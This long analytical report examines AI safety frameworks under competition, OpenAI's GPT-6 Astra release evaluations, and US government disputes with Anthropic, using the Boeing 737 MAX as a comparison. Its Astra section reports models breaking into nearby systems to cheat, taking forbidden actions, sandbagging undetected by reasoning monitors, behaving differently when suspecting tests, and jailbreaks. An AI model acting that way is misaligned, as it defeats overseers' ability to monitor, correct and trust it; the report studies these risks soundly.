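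Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, after another faulty sensor reading activated MCAS. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but could not move it by hand at high speed. They apparently restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days of the second crash, pending an explanation. The FAA waited for evidence that the two crashes had the same cause. On 12 March it still said it had found "no systemic performance issues". It grounded the aircraft the next day, when satellite data and wreckage showed that the two flights had followed similar paths.

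A later Inspector General's review found that the FAA's response was consistent with its own risk-assessment process, HSToday reported. But AVweb reported that the guidance had not changed in more than a decade and that the agency lacked measurable data on human factors. The process could therefore produce a precise forecast of crashes that was based on a guess about pilots.

### Boeing's defence and the airlines' mistakes

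Boeing argued that a mistaken MCAS activation looked like a runaway stabiliser, a fault that 737 pilots already knew how to handle. One of its officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that the trained pilot was part of the system. The company also said it had left MCAS out of the manual to avoid burdening pilots with unnecessary information. This defence has some force, because the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight used the switches and landed safely.

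The airlines made mistakes too. Indonesia's final accident report listed nine contributing factors, including a badly calibrated sensor from a repair shop in Florida, incomplete maintenance records and the crew's poor coordination. The captain of the previous flight had not recorded that his crew had needed to use the cutout switches. In Ethiopia, the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, and the first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. US investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including its failure to reduce the engines' high thrust.

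Yet both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's four-second assumption had not accounted for the many alarms one bad sensor could set off. A manufacturer that relies on pilots as the backup has to allow for ordinary pilots and imperfect maintenance. Boeing had done little to prepare pilots, and its chief technical pilot had talked one airline out of simulator training.

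### Grounding, prosecution and reform

The US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and it recommended simulator training after all. By January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, far more than it could have owed Southwest. Boeing would have saved money by being more careful, but the cost of a disaster was harder to estimate in advance than the savings from avoiding training.

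In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The Justice Department settled for a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

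Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and gives the FAA more control over manufacturer employees who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations in 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

The FAA's response to a later accident suggests that it had become quicker to act. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Portland in January 2024, the FAA grounded the affected aircraft within hours, although nobody had died. It also refused to let Boeing expand MAX production. Its routine supervision had improved less. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were still not effective.

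### How far the comparison with AI goes

The MAX only partly fits the theory of races. Competition with Airbus helps explain the hurried redesign and the resistance to pilot training. But Boeing could not claim, as an AI company might, that its rival would otherwise release something equally dangerous, because Airbus's A320neo did not have MCAS.

Aviation also had much better ways to discover and stop the harm. Crash investigators could examine the wreckage and flight recorders and publish findings about the manufacturer. The outside researchers who studied OpenAI's agents did not have that freedom. Airlines count flights and crashes, so people could compare the MAX with other aircraft. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites an unofficial estimate of about two catastrophic accidents per million flights. There is no comparable accident rate for AI,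 whose models change every few months and do many different kinds of work.

The FAA could also order every MAX in the United States to stop flying. Some proposals to license AI would give a regulator a similar power over AI systems. The FAA had not used its power when flight 302 crashed, because it was waiting for better evidence. An AI regulator would probably have less evidence than the FAA did, and would need to decide in advance how much suspicion is enough to stop a system.

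AI developers often count on a person to notice an alarm and intervene, much as Boeing assumed its pilots would. OpenAI's on-call staff failed to do so in June 2026. A developer can run unannounced drills under realistic conditions to measure how often and how quickly its staff respond correctly. If they respond too slowly, as Boeing's test pilot did, the developer learns that its backup doesn't work and can still delay deployment.

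## Company safety limits under competition: Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have tried to decide how much danger is too much before a finished product and a close rival make the decision harder. They do this in safety frameworks, written policies that tie each level of dangerous capability to the safeguards a model must have. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits the frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the companies wrote the frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote theirs, or began to, after their limits became hard to keep.

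### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | It lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
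| Hacking | It automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | It helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | It fully automates AI research, or makes progress five times faster than in 2024 for several months |

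If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. By 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what the Critical safeguards would be, so it said it would "halt further development" until it had specified them.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. It sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches that score may have crossed a threshold. If the result is unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. Testers use the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a criminal may find a way around refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since people often find better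 ways to use a model after its release.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the results and judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Top management can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside testers can submit evidence but not vote. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which staffs this work, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

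### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers how much danger other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may also "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

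OpenAI's clause covers both misuse and models that might attack somebody on their own initiative. It relies on a marginal-risk argument, which holds that a deployment is acceptable because it adds little to the danger others already create. The argument is fairly good for misuse. If a criminal can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same help, provided the two models are about equally capable. The argument is much worse for a model that might attack on its own initiative, since a second such model can go wrong when the first does not.

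The clause does not let OpenAI make its safeguards weaker than a rival's, so it does not permit the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which each team cuts safety to get ahead. But OpenAI can still respond to the least careful company by lowering its safeguards towards that company's level. If we scored safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI stood at 9 and its rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

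### Anthropic drops its automatic pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels and the safeguards required at each. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

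Anthropic said in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI adopted much the same reasoning six months later.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the automatic pause. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* explains that Anthropic would now pause only if its own leaders found two conditions true at once. Time reported that Anthropic must be leading the AI race and the risk of catastrophe must be significant. In a close race, several companies can each believe they are second, and under a rule like this none of them would have to stop.

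Anthropic put more emphasis on disclosure instead. It promised to publish roadmaps of its safety work and a risk report every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviews of those reports and includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Time reported that Anthropic had committed to matching or exceeding its competitors' safety efforts, which is demanding only if those competitors are careful.

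Anthropic told Business Insider that the change to its safety policy reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. It had also hoped that the industry would agree about the risks, but it had not. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's main argument that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

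Whether that is right depends on the rivals. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down, the others slow down somewhat too, and a catastrophe becomes less likely. But the laboratories in the model are alike, whereas Anthropic assumes that whoever took the lead would be less careful than it is. If Anthropic is right, a pause could make things worse. However, every company has a commercial reason to believe it is more careful than its rivals, and if they all believe this, none will pause.

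Critics said Anthropic had weakened under pressure. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Whether Anthropic broke a promise is debatable, because it had always said it would revise the policy, but it is harder to deny that the promise was weak. A pledge to pause is easy to keep until the company has something to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because of the pressure the pledge was supposed to withstand.

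In its defence, Anthropic (2026) said that it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. This argument has some merit. A company that has promised to stop at a threshold is tempted to interpret its tests so that it never reaches the threshold, and regular reports give outsiders something to check. In its August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic admitted the limits of its security. In November, after examining internal data, METR said that the same report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A promise to pause would not have revealed this. But METR can only publish its findings and can't make Anthropic stop.

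In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Under its earlier policy, if AI could dramatically speed up AI development, Anthropic had to have security good enough to stop state hackers from stealing the weights. It now says no frontier developer has such security. The two policies define the threshold differently, so the earlier rule might not have applied in November. If it had, Anthropic could not have complied without pausing. Under the new policy, no automatic pause followed, although the company chose later that month to delay training its next model.

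### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached its own limit in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Astra had taken no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received.

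Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The score was weak evidence because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

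OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more realistic trials, in which experts watched Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

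Irregular, the security company that also built Anthropic's hacking tests, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest realistic challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so the company could have argued for the lower rating, but it chose the more burdensome one. This is evidence that companies don't always interpret their tests in their own favour, though OpenAI confirmed the rating only two days before release, when the safeguards were ready.

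### The August pause and the unfinished rules

OpenAI had already restricted its research after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also stopped many other jobs involving Astra until they met new security rules, while jobs that met the rules continued.

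Under the new rules, OpenAI isolates risky work so that a single break-in cannot open a route to the internet. OpenAI had extended its automated monitoring to training and tests, and for Astra this monitoring covers every use of tools. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, but some smaller experiments were still on hold in September.

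OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its latest report were followed. Axios noted that this reversed the companies' usual positions, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public.

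The pause was real and apparently expensive, but it was narrower than the framework's instruction to halt further development. Whether OpenAI complied depends on what counts as having specified the Critical safeguards. It announced new controls on the same day as the possible rating, and it could argue that these were the missing standard. But in 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI was therefore deciding what a Critical model needed while one was waiting for release, which safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

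OpenAI's written rules lagged behind its practice. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

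### The safeguards at release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, management decided the safeguards were sufficient. In its published case for the release, OpenAI relied on those safeguards and did not invoke its clause about rivals.

One of the two dangers OpenAI faced was that criminals would use Astra to attack well-protected systems. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests and added classifiers to block dangerous answers. It also limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers and later to approved defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders need working demonstrations of an attack to check a flaw. When users asked for these, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

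Users often get round refusals with "jailbreaks", carefully worded requests that trick a model into helping. When tested without its classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts for hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Four outside firms attacked the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's automated searches found some new jailbreaks, which it then acted to block.

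The other danger was that Astra would attack something without being asked. To recreate the situation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by breaking into nearby systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did. In another test, the models came across a message board where other agents seemed to be talking. Sol joined in 84% of the time and took a forbidden action 52% of the time. Astra joined in 27% of the time and took no forbidden action.

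These are large improvements, but a model may behave well because it suspects a test. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its staff, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about 9% of cases, compared with under 3% for Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

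Astra had also become harder to monitor, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists among the most important facts about the launch. In one experiment, OpenAI told models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing it. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this on its own, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent.

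Monitors that also see a model's actions did better, and caught every one of Astra's break-ins in a version of the test where OpenAI had told Astra to cheat. OpenAI therefore monitors both reasoning and actions when customers use Astra with tools, and OpenAI can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs while Astra is working and doesn't approve each step first, so Astra can do some damage before the monitor intervenes.

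### Whether the danger had been reduced

OpenAI chose to release Astra just after giving the model's hacking ability its highest danger rating. In that sense, the company voluntarily deployed a known danger. But the rating describes what Astra can do without its safeguards, which were on in the version ordinary customers got.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI had reduced the danger of misuse before it deployed the model. Most users could access very little of the dangerous ability, and people with an incentive to get around the safeguards had tried and largely failed. The safeguards work only while nobody steals the weights, and OpenAI's security is reportedly too weak to keep out skilled government hackers.

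The evidence on unauthorised actions by Astra itself is mixed. Astra behaved far better than Sol in the tests, and OpenAI was not knowingly ignoring any serious misalignment. But OpenAI released the model knowing that one of its main ways of detecting misalignment had become less reliable. It voluntarily deployed a model with a risk that it had probably reduced but could not measure well.

Anthropic's February revision allowed the company to keep training and releasing models in circumstances where the old policy would have required a pause. An outsider could check whether Anthropic has done so by comparing each model released since February with the old policy's requirements. If every model would have met them, the revision has so far changed little except what Anthropic promises. If Anthropic released a model it knew would not have met them, then by its own former standard it voluntarily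 deployed a known danger.

Judging OpenAI's case requires different evidence, much of it private. The public has only a summary of the report on Astra's safeguards. The full report, with the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, might show how much risk OpenAI thought remained and whether it set the passing scores before seeing the results. If managers changed a standard after Astra failed it, or discussed a competitor's launch date while judging the safeguards, the release would look much more like a concession to competition. Records from after the release would also help, especially records of serious actions that the monitors missed.

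OpenAI may already be legally required to publish some risk assessments. In May, OpenAI (2026) said it has a separate governance framework to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and then released its latest models without them. According to Forlini (2026), this may have broken California's law.

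The best public evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release came later in September, when the company cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions. OpenAI said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The cancellation probably cost OpenAI less than cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have, because it already had a very capable model on sale. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) agrees with the decision but objects to a private company making it. Governments had seldom made such decisions, though the United States had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model that June.

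## The US government and Anthropic in 2026: a forced withdrawal and a demand for wider use

In 2026 the US government twice tried to override Anthropic's decisions about how people could use its models. In February the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, including two uses Anthropic thought it wasn't safe for. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it thought safe enough to release. The June dispute lasted 18 days, while the Pentagon dispute is still in court.

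### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, two months after its limited preview of Mythos, Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that they had similar technical foundations. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that limited what it would discuss about hacking, biology and chemistry. It had warned that without these safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage". By releasing the model, Anthropic therefore took the risk that the safeguards would fail, much as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra three months later.

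At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The department used its power over exports, which the government had never applied to particular AI models. Americans could in principle have kept using the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality overnight. Its older models stayed online.

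The government had learned of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's later explanation that the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards.

Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported the government's side two days after the shutdown. A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness had damaged the government's trust. On this account, officials objected to the company's response as well as to the weakness itself.

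Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a summary of its statement, the company had reviewed the technique and found that it revealed only minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic added that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard industry-wide would halt nearly all new releases.

Anthropic also objected to the procedure. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. But in a statement carried by ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

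Anthropic was probably right that few models could meet a standard of having no jailbreaks, since even Astra had some. A more useful standard would measure how much dangerous help somebody can get by using the jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added very little, because other models already offered the same help. This marginal-risk argument about misuse is fairly good if the facts are right. But most of the public information about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials were overreacting or the company was playing down a serious fault.

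The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said it would bring Fable 5 back gradually, and that it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations. The government was therefore deciding who could have Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, as well as whether Anthropic could release it.

### Voluntary tests and the threat of a shutdown

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing new models. Under it, the government could examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release. Fable 5 came out a week after the order, so it could not have gone through a full month of this testing.

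Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government has in effect created a licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. After 12 June, every developer knew that officials could force a new model off the market within days of its launch. That gave developers a strong reason to offer their models for testing first and to treat a request for delay as an instruction. Lawfare's example is OpenAI, which initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

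The comparison with licensing isn't exact, because an AI developer can still release a model without permission unless the government acts to stop it. Export controls also apply to foreigners, so a company that can verify its customers' nationality could continue to serve Americans. But this makes little difference to a company that sells the same model worldwide and can't easily separate its customers by nationality.

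An ordinary licensing system would also let developers read the conditions in advance and usually appeal a refusal. The government has offered them little of this. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials were still withholding details of the framework five months after the order. Developers therefore have to worry about refusal, as they would under a licensing system, without knowing what they must do to avoid it.

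### What the Pentagon wanted

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the earlier dispute, drawing on both sides' emails and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, and by January 2026 those terms allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive hacking operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which in practice meant fully autonomous weapons.

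For a long time this did not bother the Pentagon. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the new name for the defence secretary), ordered his staff to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

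The Pentagon was asking for general permission, not approval of a particular weapon or surveillance programme. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), it wanted this permission to cover even the most sensitive military and intelligence work.

### Why Anthropic refused

Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei said Anthropic's training and testing had convinced it that Claude was not safe for either prohibited use. Language models make mistakes and sometimes don't do what people want, and the risk is greater when they act with little supervision. Anthropic did not think Claude could conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause.

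Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A rule that allowed every lawful use would therefore permit surveillance that lawmakers had never considered. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is mainly a manufacturer's judgment about its own product. An aircraft maker can set a maximum take-off weight without trying to run the airline, and the plane is unsafe above that weight even if flying it is legal. The objection to surveillance is partly technical, but it also depends on a political view about what the government should be allowed to do. Anthropic has no special authority on that question, but it can decline to sell a product for a purpose it opposes, as other companies do.

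Anthropic could not have enforced either prohibition, because it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use. The prohibitions existed only in the contract, so even if the Pentagon had accepted them, Anthropic would have had to trust it to obey them.

### The ultimatum and the penalty

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a risk to the military supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that the Pentagon needs it.

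On 26 February Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move its work to another supplier. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

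Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the maximum value of the disputed Pentagon contract.

The Pentagon found a replacement within hours of its break with Anthropic, when OpenAI announced its own deal. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just benefited from his company's punishment, so the memo is poor evidence of what the agreement contained. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers is more informative, because it suggests that none of them had insisted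 on limits like Anthropic's before the break.

A developer faces the same difficulty when it considers holding back a release. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, assuming the Pentagon obeyed the contract, but it would make such weapons safer only if Claude's replacement was more reliable or came with equally strict terms. The refusal might also encourage others to refuse. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity. Their employers did not join the brief.

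### The Pentagon's argument

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He later gave two examples of Anthropic interfering. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

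The complaint about the phone call is reasonable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer. But the military would have needed to call only about the two prohibited uses. The other example is weaker, because nobody has shown that the executive tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it.

Evidence about how the Pentagon runs Claude showed that the fear of sabotage was unfounded. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot change it or switch it off. It can provide a new version only as a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly train its own moral views into a model before delivering it.

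That is possible, and testing might miss it, since models can behave differently when they suspect a test. But the same is true of any developer, including the Pentagon's other suppliers. Signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk either, because a company that wanted to sabotage its model could sign and do it anyway. It is therefore hard to believe that the contract terms made Anthropic a security risk.

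### The courts disagree

Anthropic had to sue twice because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, the Pentagon had designated it under two separate laws.

| Law behind the designation | Court | Rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sabotage of national security systems | Federal district court in San Francisco | The court blocked the designation temporarily on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
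| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on security in government purchasing | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | The court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the government's records from before the disagreement became public, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. Congress wrote the law to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and Anthropic was not one. Lin also found that the government should have given the company a chance to respond before penalising it. She left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

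A week later, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the other law was still in force, so he was not necessarily defying the court ruling.

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it had contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict. In September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "had ample support" for considering Claude a national security risk. The majority thought it was the Secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

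*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, criticised the ruling for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where there is no sign of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) considers a rehearing likely, because the full court has since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November.

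The judges disagreed about how far the government can go in punishing a company for its view on whether its AI is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for that use.

### When the user consents and the developer does not

Suppose the Pentagon had put Claude into an autonomous weapon despite the contract, after Anthropic had told the officers in charge that the model was unreliable. The officers would have been voluntarily deploying a known danger, but their decision would fall under involuntary deployment in Critch and Krueger's tree, because Anthropic had not permitted it.

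That is a strange result, because nobody would have lost control of the model in the usual sense. Better security at Anthropic wouldn't have helped, since the Pentagon was a legitimate customer with its own access. A law limiting such weapons might have helped, or a contract the company could enforce.

If the government had successfully used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic's own staff might have prepared the model and handed it over, but only because the law required it. Critch and Krueger specify "voluntary" permission, so this should count as an involuntary deployment too.

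A company that signs because of a threat is harder to classify. Companies often accept terms they dislike to win a contract, and that is still a choice. But Hegseth threatened much more than the loss of a contract. He also tried to stop Anthropic from doing business with thousands of other companies. A reasonable test is whether refusing would cost the developer more than the deal is worth. By this test, a rival deployed its model voluntarily if it accepted the Pentagon's terms because it wanted the work. If Anthropic had given in on 27 February, its consent would have been at least partly coerced. Judge Lin made a similar distinction when she said that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but could not punish one for speaking out.

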